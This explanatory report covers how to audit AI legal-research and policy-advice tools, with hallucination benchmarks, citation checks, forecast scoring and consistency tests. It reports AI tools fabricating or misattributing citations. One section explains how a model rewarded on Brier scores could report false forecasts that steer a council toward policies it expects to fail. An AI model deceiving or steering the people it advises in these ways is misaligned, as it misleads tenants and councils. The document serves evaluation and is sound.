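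The researchers registered their questions before running the test, so they couldn't later drop the ones that gave inconvenient results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. For example, an answer would count as hallucinated if it correctly said that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

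Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly sourced answers to 65% of the questions. Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its answers were incomplete, and more than two in five of the rest were hallucinated. An auditor should report the hallucination rate both overall and among complete answers, since a tool can lower its overall rate by answering fewer questions.

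Most of the tools' links led to real documents, so a vendor could advertise "hallucination-free" citations. Lexis+ AI cited *Arturo D.*, a California case, as good law and gave *People v Lopez* as support, though *Lopez* had overturned *Arturo D.* When the researchers asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, the same tool offered a real case by a different judge.

Answer length also affects these rates. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer usually contains more claims that could be wrong. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims has an 82% chance of being entirely right, and one with 20 claims has a 67% chance.

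A fourth rater, working only from the written instructions, re-marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. The definition was evidently clear enough for different lawyers to apply. The rates themselves are a poor guide to current products, because they describe products from spring 2024 and the researchers chose many of the questions to probe known weaknesses.

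Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) tested three legal AI products, ChatGPT, and lawyers working without generative AI on 200 US legal research questions, mostly of the kinds lawyers in private practice face. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each response without knowing who or what had produced it. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

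These scores can't be compared with Magesh and colleagues' rates, because Vals AI gave partial credit. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, source quality 40% and presentation 10%, so an accurate, well-presented answer with no valid sources could still score 60%. Vals AI also suggests that the lawyers lost marks because their shorter answers left out points in the reference answers, though a client might not have missed those points.

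Vendors could withdraw from the study before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The published scores may therefore make the market look better than it is.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a newer test with stricter scoring. It has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice, each marked against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and the main score is the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion. Good presentation therefore can't make up for a missing source, but a small slip counts as much as a disastrous one. The test is also run on language models themselves, so it doesn't show how a product built on one will perform.

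There is still little public evidence about the products, and Daniel Ho, one of Magesh's co-authors, says in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), "We know surprisingly little about the performance of legal AI systems." Ho and colleagues recommend that testers with few resources focus on areas where people are most likely to ask a consumer chatbot for advice, such as bankruptcy and child custody. A city with a housing assistant has a similar reason to run its own test.

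### Fabricated sources in courts and reports

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of court decisions about hallucinated material, usually fake citations. With some exceptions, it includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

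New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. An auditor can't turn these counts into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fake citations went unnoticed. The database also shows little about real cases cited for the wrong point, which are harder for a judge to spot.

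False citations also appear in material that policy advice draws on. In June 2026, a KPMG report about AI turned out to contain many hallucinations (Hale, *A major KPMG report on AI...*, 2026).

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examines 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations in 2025 were hallucinated. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of these errors. If an assistant cites a study to the council, the auditor has to find the study itself, because finding the same reference in another paper doesn't prove that the study exists.

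### Using judgments to find missing issues

Checking an answer's sources doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out. The housing auditor wrote a list of issues by hand, but court judgments can supply many such lists. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) draws them from 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments to create a dataset called LEGIT, short for legal issue trees.

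A language model turns each judgment into a tree. The top level contains what the claimant asked for and what the court ordered. The levels below contain the issues the court had to settle first, each with a party's argument and the court's conclusion. Some issues divide into further issues. In one case, the beneficiary of an insurance policy sued the insurer after a death. The insurer had to pay only if the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Whether it was external depended on whether the person had choked or had died of an existing illness.

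The AI system under test receives the facts and the claim, and has to predict the court's order and explain why. The right order earns 5 points. Mentioning the issues earns up to 2 more points, and reaching the court's conclusion on them earns up to 3, with both amounts divided equally among the issues.

Suppose a housing case depends on four issues: how serious the damp was, whether the tenant gave notice, whether the landlord had time to make repairs and whether the tenant caused the damp. One answer predicts the right order but discusses only the seriousness of the damp, which it gets right. It scores 5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 6.25. Another answer discusses all four issues and gets three right, but its mistake on the fourth leads to the wrong order. It scores 0 + 2 + 2.25 = 4.25. The first answer scores higher although it never mentions notice. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Evaluation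 of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* that a model can reach a legally correct answer through flawed reasoning. An auditor should report the scores for issues separately from the score for the order.

Lawyers agree closely when they mark answers this way. Two groups of Korean lawyers independently marked answers to 44 problems containing 300 issues. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.87, and researchers usually look for at least 0.67. Part of this agreement probably comes from the 5 points for the order, since it's easy to see whether a prediction matches what the court did. The figure also measures only agreement on whether an answer matches the judgment, and lawyers might still disagree about whether the judgment was right.

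Lee and colleagues left out cases likely to depend on a judge's discretion, including claims for damages, so their method wouldn't help check advice about how much compensation a tenant deserves. The facts given to the AI may also hint at the result, because they come from the whole judgment, which the judge wrote after deciding the case. When the researchers inspected a sample, they found that some descriptions were not neutral.

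LEGIT also doesn't check citations, because several cases may support the same point. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court cases associated with one rule about debtors who give away property, but each judgment cited only one or two. An auditor who accepted only the court's own citations would mark many good answers wrong.

Checking citations is easier when a model is summarising a document the auditor has. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the issues from about 330,000 Italian tax judgments, at roughly $0.0035 each. Their software then deleted any citation it couldn't find in the original judgment. A city could use a similar method to draft issue lists from past housing cases and have lawyers correct a sample.

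### How many answers to check

Suppose an auditor draws 300 answers at random from the assistant's records and finds no fabricated source in any of them. If a proportion p of all answers contain a fabricated source, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size approximates this upper limit, and also gives the 1.2% for Utah's 250 patients.

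If the assistant gives 50,000 answers a year, a rate of 1% would mean 500 answers with a fabricated source. The auditor would need about 3,000 answers with no fabricated sources to lower the limit to 0.1%. One fabricated source among the original 300 answers would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to questions like those in the sample. If 30 of the 300 were about eviction, the limit for eviction advice is about 10%, so the auditor may want to draw extra answers on the subjects where mistakes do the most harm. Asking 30 questions ten times each may give little more information than asking them once, if the assistant tends to invent a source for the same questions every time. The calculation also assumes that the auditor catches every fabricated source. If the check finds only 80% of them, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

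Reading sources takes much longer than looking them up, so an auditor might check that every source cited in the 300 answers exists, but read the sources for only a random 100 answers. If 8 of the 100 misstate a source, the true rate is probably between 4% and 15%. That range might be enough to show the assistant isn't ready, but it would be too wide to distinguish two versions that differ by a few percentage points.

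### Why winning in court is a poor answer key

Counting how often people who follow the advice win is a poor substitute for these checks, because a court's decision also depends on the facts and the judge. A tenant with excellent advice can still lose because a witness wasn't believable. Poor legal work can also succeed. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin says that some lawyers still win despite hallucinated citations, "because they were right on the merits". In one case a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 over the use of AI and still granted part of the motion.

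With enough cases, some of this luck would average out. Suppose tenants win 70% of the time with good advice and 60% of the time with poor advice, and their cases are otherwise alike. An auditor would need about 350 decided cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If nine in ten disputes settle, the auditor would have to follow about 3,500 disputes in each group.

Settlement also changes which cases the auditor sees. If landlords give in whenever a tenant's position is clearly strong, only the doubtful cases reach a judge. The court records would then omit the assistant's best advice and make its success rate look lower than it is.

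### When every claim is true

The assistant's advice to the tenant could still be bad even if it corrected every mistake, so that the answer described the current law, cited a case that supports it, got the sum right and explained how to give notice. The tenant may be about to apply for another flat, where an eviction case on record would count against them even if they won. A free city inspection might have got the damp repaired within two weeks.

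Legal briefs can go wrong in the same way. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief can contain these mistakes even if every case it cites is real. To catch them, Hicks recommends review by a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

Policy advice can mislead by leaving out evidence, even when every claim in it is true. The assistant could give the council accurate summaries of four studies that found harm from rent caps and omit four equally good ones that found little harm. An auditor who had listed the main studies beforehand would notice the omission. But if the assistant mentioned all eight and gave more weight to the first four, the auditor would have to judge, rather than look up, whether that weighting was reasonable.

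## Auditing policy advice before its results are known

The council has to vote on the rent cap this year, but the cap's effect on the number of rental homes will take about ten years to appear. In the meantime, an auditor can test the forecasts behind the assistant's recommendation. Some of them can be checked within a year or two, and the auditor can also test the assistant on similar forecasts about policies in other cities.

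### Turning advice into forecasts

Suppose the assistant advises against the cap because it would make flats harder to find. This claim gives no date or measure, so no later event could clearly contradict it. The auditor therefore asks for a conditional forecast, which applies only if a stated condition is met: "If the council adopts the cap by 31 March, the rental vacancy rate will fall below 4% within two years (70% likely)." The auditor must also decide in advance which survey to use for the vacancy rate and whether a weaker cap would meet the condition.

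A forecast should be hard enough to reveal some skill. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI system that screens forecasting questions. According to these instructions, a good question has an answer that is not almost certain, and further research should change the forecast. "The city will still have some empty flats in two years" would meet neither condition.

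The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The assistant scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if vacancy falls below 4% and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's score on average. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. A forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

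### How many forecasts an audit needs

One score shows very little, because a forecaster who is right to say 70% will still score 0.49 three times in ten. Suppose the auditor collects events that the assistant rated 70% likely and counts how many happen. If the true rate is about 70%, the number of resolved forecasts needed to measure it to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 81

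Getting within 5 points would take about 323 forecasts. If councils adopt only half of the policies, the auditor has to collect about 162 conditional forecasts for 81 to count.

The formula assumes that the forecasts are independent, and policy forecasts rarely are. Rents, vacancies and building permits in one city all depend on the same local economy. Suppose the auditor has 100 resolved forecasts, ten about each of ten cities, and the correlation between whether two forecasts about the same city come true is 0.3. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, which leaves the equivalent of 27 independent forecasts and a margin of error of about 17 points. More forecasts about the same ten cities would add little, so it would be better to add cities. The auditor also needs forecasts from different years, because a recession or a rise in interest rates can affect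 all the cities at once.

### Backtesting on past policies

An auditor who needs 81 results before this year's vote may use a backtest, in which the assistant advises on an old decision as if the result were still unknown. For example, the auditor could describe a city that considered a rent cap in 2015 and compare the assistant's forecast of the 2017 vacancy rate with the actual rate.

However, the model may have learned the result in training, and then the test measures its memory. Telling the model to ignore events after 2015 doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor can't tell from the answer whether it complied. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many forms of this "temporal leakage" make published results hard to trust.

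An assistant that searches the web can also find the answer there. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter for pages from before a given date on 393 questions with known answers. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the date, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. This can happen, for instance, when publishers update old pages or show links to newer articles beside them. In a forecasting experiment, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.24 with leak-free documents and 0.10 with documents that leaked heavily. The leaks made a forecaster that was barely better than saying 50% every time look excellent.

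A safer backtest uses policies whose results appeared after the model's training data ends, and gives the assistant a fixed set of documents saved before the decision. The first requirement rules out most of the policies a council would like to learn from, because training data from 2026 may include the results of every rent cap old enough to have ten years of data.

### The option nobody tried

Only the adopted policy has an outcome, whether the auditor waits or looks back. A bank can reduce the problem of selective labels by lending to a few applicants it would normally turn away, but a city can't both adopt and reject a cap to compare the results.

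Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, distinguish forecasts that are correct for the options people might take from forecasts that are also correct for the options they won't. The difference matters because the forecast can influence the choice. Suppose the council wants to stop rents rising, and the assistant's best estimate of the chance of success is 50% with a rent cap and 10% without. If it reports these figures, the council adopts the cap and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If it instead reports a 5% chance with the cap, the council rejects the cap and nobody ever checks the 5%. Only the 10% forecast is scored, and its expected score is 0.09, which is lower and therefore better. A developer who trained the assistant to get good Brier scores could therefore be training it to steer councils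 towards policies it expects to fail. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't, in general, guarantee correct forecasts when the forecasts affect what happens.

Two accurate conditional forecasts can also give the wrong idea of a policy's effect. Suppose rent caps have no effect on vacancy, and a city's housing market is equally likely to be tight or loose. Vacancy falls below 4% in 90% of tight markets and 20% of loose ones. Councils adopt caps in 80% of tight markets and 20% of loose ones. Vacancy will then fall below 4% in 76% of cities with a cap (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 34% of cities without one. The 42-point gap arises only because councils adopt caps more often when flats are already scarce.

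In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who might expect a weak economy if the Democrats win an election, but only because a weak economy would help them win. To avoid mistaking a cause for an effect in this way, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, ask forecasters to assume that the government introduces the policy immediately and that everything else stays the same at first. The forecasts are then about the policy's effect, which is what the council wants to know, but no single city's records can show that effect.

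### Randomised and staggered adoption

An experiment across several cities can provide some of the missing evidence. Suppose a state picks 20 of 40 willing cities at random to introduce a rent cap now, while the others wait. The waiting cities show roughly what would have happened without caps, so the auditor can score the assistant's forecasts both with and without a cap for the group, though not for any one city. If vacancy falls below 4% in 14 of the capped cities and 8 of the others, the estimated effect is 30 percentage points. The margin of error is also about 30 points, so the experiment would barely distinguish a large effect from none. The comparison could also mislead if tenants who can't find a flat in a capped city move to an uncapped one next door.

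More often, cities adopt a policy at different times for their own reasons. Suppose average vacancy falls from 6% to 4% in cities that adopt caps early, and from 7% to 6% over the same period in cities that adopt them later. The estimated effect is a fall of one percentage point, assuming vacancy would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. That assumption would be wrong if the early cities acted because their markets were tightening faster. The comparison also ends once the later cities adopt caps, so it usually can't measure the effect after ten years.

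### Testing forecasts in simulated worlds

A simulation can run both options from the same starting point. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 language models written reports on simulated worlds and asked what would happen next. They replayed each world about 1,000 times to estimate the true probabilities. In one test, the models forecast how many people in a region of 5,000 would catch a disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of residents received a vaccine.

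All 23 models that answered every vaccine question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. On the same epidemics without a vaccine, though, only 7 of the 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations. In a strategy game, the researchers revealed one fact about the future and asked the models to revise their forecasts. Where the fact mattered, the models usually revised in the right direction, but often by too much or too little. On average, the revisions did not improve the forecasts.

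The models also underestimated how high numbers could go. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile about a quarter of the time. They exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time at the longest horizon in the game, and 82% of the time at 20 weeks on historical US measles data. A council that uses the top of an AI system's range as a bad-case figure might therefore underprepare.

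The researchers ran most models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, so an assistant that reasons for longer might do better. The simulations are also much simpler than a real city. They are more useful for finding weaknesses than for showing that an assistant is ready to advise a council.

### Early indicators

An auditor can sometimes estimate a ten-year result from what happens in the first year. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine several early indicators into a single prediction of the final outcome. Suppose that a year after the state's experiment began, the average capped city has issued 100 fewer building permits than the average uncapped city, and its landlords have sold 200 more flats to owner-occupiers. Older records from elsewhere suggest that each missing permit goes with two fewer rental homes after ten years, and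 each sale with one fewer. The estimated loss is 100 × 2 + 200 × 1 = 400 rental homes per city. The auditor can compare this estimate with the assistant's forecast nine years before the actual result is known.

The method makes three assumptions. The first is that the capped and uncapped cities were alike to begin with, apart from differences the auditor can adjust for. Random assignment satisfies this assumption. The second, called surrogacy, is that the cap affects the final number of homes only through the indicators. If landlords also cut back on maintenance and some buildings become uninhabitable in year eight, the estimate of 400 will be too low. The third is that the relationship in the older records still holds in the cities under study. Surrogacy is the hardest to defend because the auditor can't test it with these two sets of data. The experiment has no ten-year results yet, and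 the older records don't show which cities had caps.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California that had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three other sites. Their predictions, based on employment, earnings and welfare data from the first six quarters, came close to the true long-term effects. The standard error of the employment estimate was 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the full nine years. This is good evidence for similar job-training programmes. The researchers suggest building a library of indicators that have worked for each type of policy. An auditor of housing advice would need that library to include indicators for rent caps.

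Early indicators can improve while the long-term outcome gets worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change to an online service could increase use in the short term but drive customers away in the long term. It also warns that hidden common causes can make an effect look larger than it is. For example, growth may lead a city both to issue more permits and to keep more rental homes, which would exaggerate the effect of each permit.

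*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that short tests were worth some loss of reliability, since the company could run more of them. A council deciding on one rent cap can't make up for a wrong answer by running more tests.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues reward forecasters without using the outcome. They recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into two groups that can't communicate, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to look for the right answer. An auditor could ask two such groups how many rental homes the cap would cost the city and compare the assistant's figure with theirs.

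The researchers first tried the idea on ten questions whose answers would soon be known, about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on accuracy, and the second for prizes based on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The third had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for actual accuracy did slightly better than the group that predicted the panel. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that predicting an expert panel differs slightly from two groups predicting each other,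 so the experiment tested a close variant of the method.

In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters used the full method to estimate how 13 US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected little from a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, which fits a later study of European regions that found limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues note that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

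The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual figure was nearly 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but there had been nearly 317,000 deaths that year before the end of September. Reciprocal scoring rewards two groups for agreeing closely, even if they agree because they share a mistake.

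The method can also discourage people from using what they know. A forecaster who has read an obscure but important report has a reason to ignore it if the other group probably hasn't seen it. In a survey after the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. Friends in different groups could also agree on their answers in advance. An auditor who used AI systems as forecasters would face a similar problem even without collusion, because two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

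### AI forecasters and skilled people

On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical method to extend the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems kept improving while the human baseline stayed fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation.

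Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that no human or AI forecaster had reliably beaten that price. A good score on those questions may therefore be due in large part to the market price.

In a more recent contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.

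These results don't automatically apply to a housing assistant. The leading systems are usually built for forecasting, and Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. Policy advice also depends on conditional forecasts, where the evidence of AI skill is weaker. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

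### From good forecasts to good advice

Even perfect forecasts wouldn't settle whether the council should adopt the cap. Suppose it would save current tenants $100 a month but leave the city with 2,000 fewer rental homes in ten years. Councillors could reasonably vote either way, depending on whether they care more about current tenants or people who will need a home later. Two assistants could therefore make the same forecasts and earn the same Brier scores but give opposite advice.

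A bad forecast doesn't always lead to bad advice. If the council would accept losing up to 3,000 homes under the cap, forecasts of 500 and 2,500 support the same decision. The auditor can look for this threshold by giving the assistant different figures for the loss and asking for its recommendation each time. If the recommendation changes at 3,000 homes and the assistant's forecast ranges from 500 to 6,000, the forecast is too uncertain to support firm advice. If the assistant opposes the cap even when the auditor sets the loss at zero, its recommendation doesn't depend on the forecast.

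## Testing whether advice is consistent and even-handed

An auditor can find some of a system's errors without knowing the right answers, by asking it related questions and comparing the answers. The simplest method is to ask the same question again. Other tests change the question in a way that should change the answer predictably, or change a detail about the user that shouldn't affect the answer.

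### Asking the same question again

Suppose the auditor asks the housing assistant ten times whether a tenant can withhold rent without giving written notice first, and it answers yes seven times. Three of the ten answers are wrong if the law allows this, and seven are wrong if it doesn't. The auditor can therefore tell, without looking up the law, that at least 30% of the answers are wrong.

The same reasoning works for a set of questions. If the assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions ten times each, and on average 8% of its answers to a question differ from the majority answer, at least 8% of all the answers are wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, because the majority answer can be wrong too.

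Ten runs give only a rough idea of how the assistant will behave. After seven yeses in ten, the long-run share of yeses could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. An assistant that says no in a quarter of runs still has about a 6% chance of giving ten yeses in a row. To be 95% confident that it says no in fewer than 5% of runs, the auditor would need 59 yeses in a row.

An assistant might say yes 70% of the time when asked whether one damp bedroom justifies withholding rent. A lawyer could defend either answer, so an auditor can't conclude that the other 30% are wrong. But two tenants with identical facts have a 42% chance of getting opposite advice (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so one may stop paying rent while the other keeps paying. The assistant could avoid this by telling every tenant that lawyers disagree and explaining the risks of each choice. An auditor should count that as a consistent answer,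 not as a refusal.

Each run should start a new conversation, because a chatbot may repeat an earlier answer from the same conversation. The auditor should also use the settings that tenants get, record the model version, and ask the same questions again a few months later. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes a study in which Carissa Chen asked 16 commercial models 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts, in more than 800,000 queries. Chen concluded that the answers were inconsistent over time.

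### How stable legal answers are

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave three models summaries of 500 US appeals in which one judge had dissented, including the best arguments for both sides. They asked each model 20 times per case which party should win, with the temperature, which controls the randomness of answers, set to zero. Claude 3.5 still named different winners across the 20 runs in 10.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 43% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%.

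A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the same arguments differently from one run to the next.

How consistently a model answers a repeated question depends heavily on the type of task. *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) summarises a study that ran each legal task 1,000 times on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models answered multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge consistently 97% to 100% of the time. On complex tasks, consistency fell to between 17% and 61% for applying the law to new facts, and below 26% for finding relevant authorities. Answers were more consistent on shorter, simpler versions of these tasks. The study counted answers as consistent only if both the reasoning and the conclusion matched, so the conclusions alone varied less than these figures suggest.

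Rewording a question is a harder test than repeating it. *Generative Gap Filling* reanalyses an experiment by Choi, who gave GPT-4.1 five contract disputes in 2,000 different wordings each. The verdict changed in at most 3% of the rewordings for two disputes and in 2% to 9% for a third. For the other two, the estimates ran from 28% to 52%. An average over all five would hide this difference, so an auditor should report results for each question separately. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) systematically varied the wording of questions about 138 insurance scenarios and also found unstable answers.

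Some newer models reverse their verdicts less often. *Jagged Judges* (2026) asked models to choose between opposing arguments. When the same prompt was repeated, the verdict changed 1.1% of the time for Claude 4.6 Opus and 3.7% for GPT-5.4. Swapping the order of the arguments changed about 2% of verdicts for each model. The test didn't use the legal questions given to the older models, so the figures don't show how much legal advice has improved. Verdicts were also easier to change on items where human raters had disagreed, which suggests that contested questions need the most repetition.

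### Logical consistency checks

Answers to different questions can also contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general test. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be inputs, and let f(x) be the model's answer to input x. The auditor looks for a relation P between inputs which guarantees that the right answers have some relation Q, whatever those answers are. A consistent model must then satisfy:

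P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For example, if two defendants differ only in that the second has one more crime on their record, the second can't deserve bail more than the first, whatever the right standard for bail is. A model that refuses bail to the first and grants it to the second has therefore made at least one mistake. The check can't show whether the model was too harsh on the first defendant, too lenient on the second, or both.

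The check also works on contested questions. One lawyer might defend refusing bail to the first defendant and another might defend granting it to the second, but no lawyer could sensibly defend both decisions. Experts can disagree about the answers as long as they agree on the rule that connects them. For housing, a natural rule is that worse damp can't weaken a tenant's case for withholding rent. Lawyers might reject this rule if severe damp made the flat legally uninhabitable and the tenant then had to use a different remedy, so the auditor should check the rule with them before running the test.

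Fluri and colleagues tried the bail check on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the records of 1,560 defendants from the COMPAS data. They made ten altered versions of each record, some clearly better and some clearly worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail to the original defendant but granted it when the record was worse. Finding this inconsistency didn't require knowing whether any of these defendants would have reoffended.

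They also tested a smaller language model, trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, on 500 cases. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, and did so only when the predicted probability of a violation was already close to 50%. They then reworded the fact that received the most attention from the model, which reversed half of its "no violation" predictions and 7% of its "violation" predictions. Finding that fact required access to the model's internals, so an audit that reworded facts at random and checked only the outputs would have made the model look much more reliable than it was.

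Their third set of tests used forecasts. They counted a pair or group of forecasts as a strong violation if it scored above 0.2 on an inconsistency scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | What has to hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording | The same question in other words gets the same forecast | 31% | 13% |
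| Order over time | The number of people who have ever climbed Everest can't fall | 42% | 16% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 69% | 59% |

GPT-4 did much better than the older model on the first three checks but only slightly better on the fourth. These results are from 2023, and both models are obsolete. GPT-4o-mini, a later small model, still failed a negation check on 43% of questions in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which used a different measure of inconsistency.

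Developers can fix one kind of inconsistency without fixing the others. In the 2024 study, adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy the negation check cut its failures on that check from 43% to 9%. Adjusting them for consistency between rewordings left the negation failures almost unchanged, at 44%. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its negation failures fell from 11% to 3%, but its failures on Bayes' rule rose from 59% to 69%. An auditor should therefore keep some checks secret, since a developer who knows the whole list can train for it.

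More recently, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026), in *Time as Structure*, tested GPT-5.4 on seven rulings about whether someone had brought a UK employment claim in time. They asked it six separate questions about each ruling, including what the deadline was, when the claim was filed and how many days late it was. The number of days late must equal the filing date minus the deadline. In four of the seven cases, the model's answers contradicted each other. Its verdict always matched the number of days late it gave, but in those four cases that number didn't match the dates.

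When the researchers asked all six questions in one request, the contradictions disappeared, but the number of correct verdicts fell from five to four. A smaller model, Gemma 4, also stopped contradicting itself, and its correct verdicts fell from four of six to two of seven. These samples are too small to show that accuracy really fell, but they provide no evidence that greater consistency improved accuracy.

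### Checking policy forecasts for contradictions

Consistency checks can also show the minimum size of an error. Suppose the assistant says there is a 70% chance that the city's vacancy rate will fall below 4% within two years and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance that it won't. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%, so at least one must be off by 7.5 percentage points or more.

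The auditor can even test forecasts about a policy the council will reject, which can't be scored with the Brier score. Suppose the assistant says vacancy has a 70% chance of falling below 4% if the council adopts a rent cap and a 40% chance if it doesn't. If the assistant doesn't know how the council will vote, its overall forecast must then lie between 40% and 70%, so 80% would contradict the other two forecasts.

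Passing these checks proves little. A forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the negation and rewording checks without knowing anything. The two conditional forecasts could also both be 20 points too high and still be consistent with each other.

An occasional failure doesn't show that a system is bad overall. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, on 200,000 positions where turning or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. The program's evaluations range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and they changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of the positions. Failures this rare may be acceptable to a council using forecasts but not to a tenant facing eviction, so the auditor should report how often failures happen and how serious they are.

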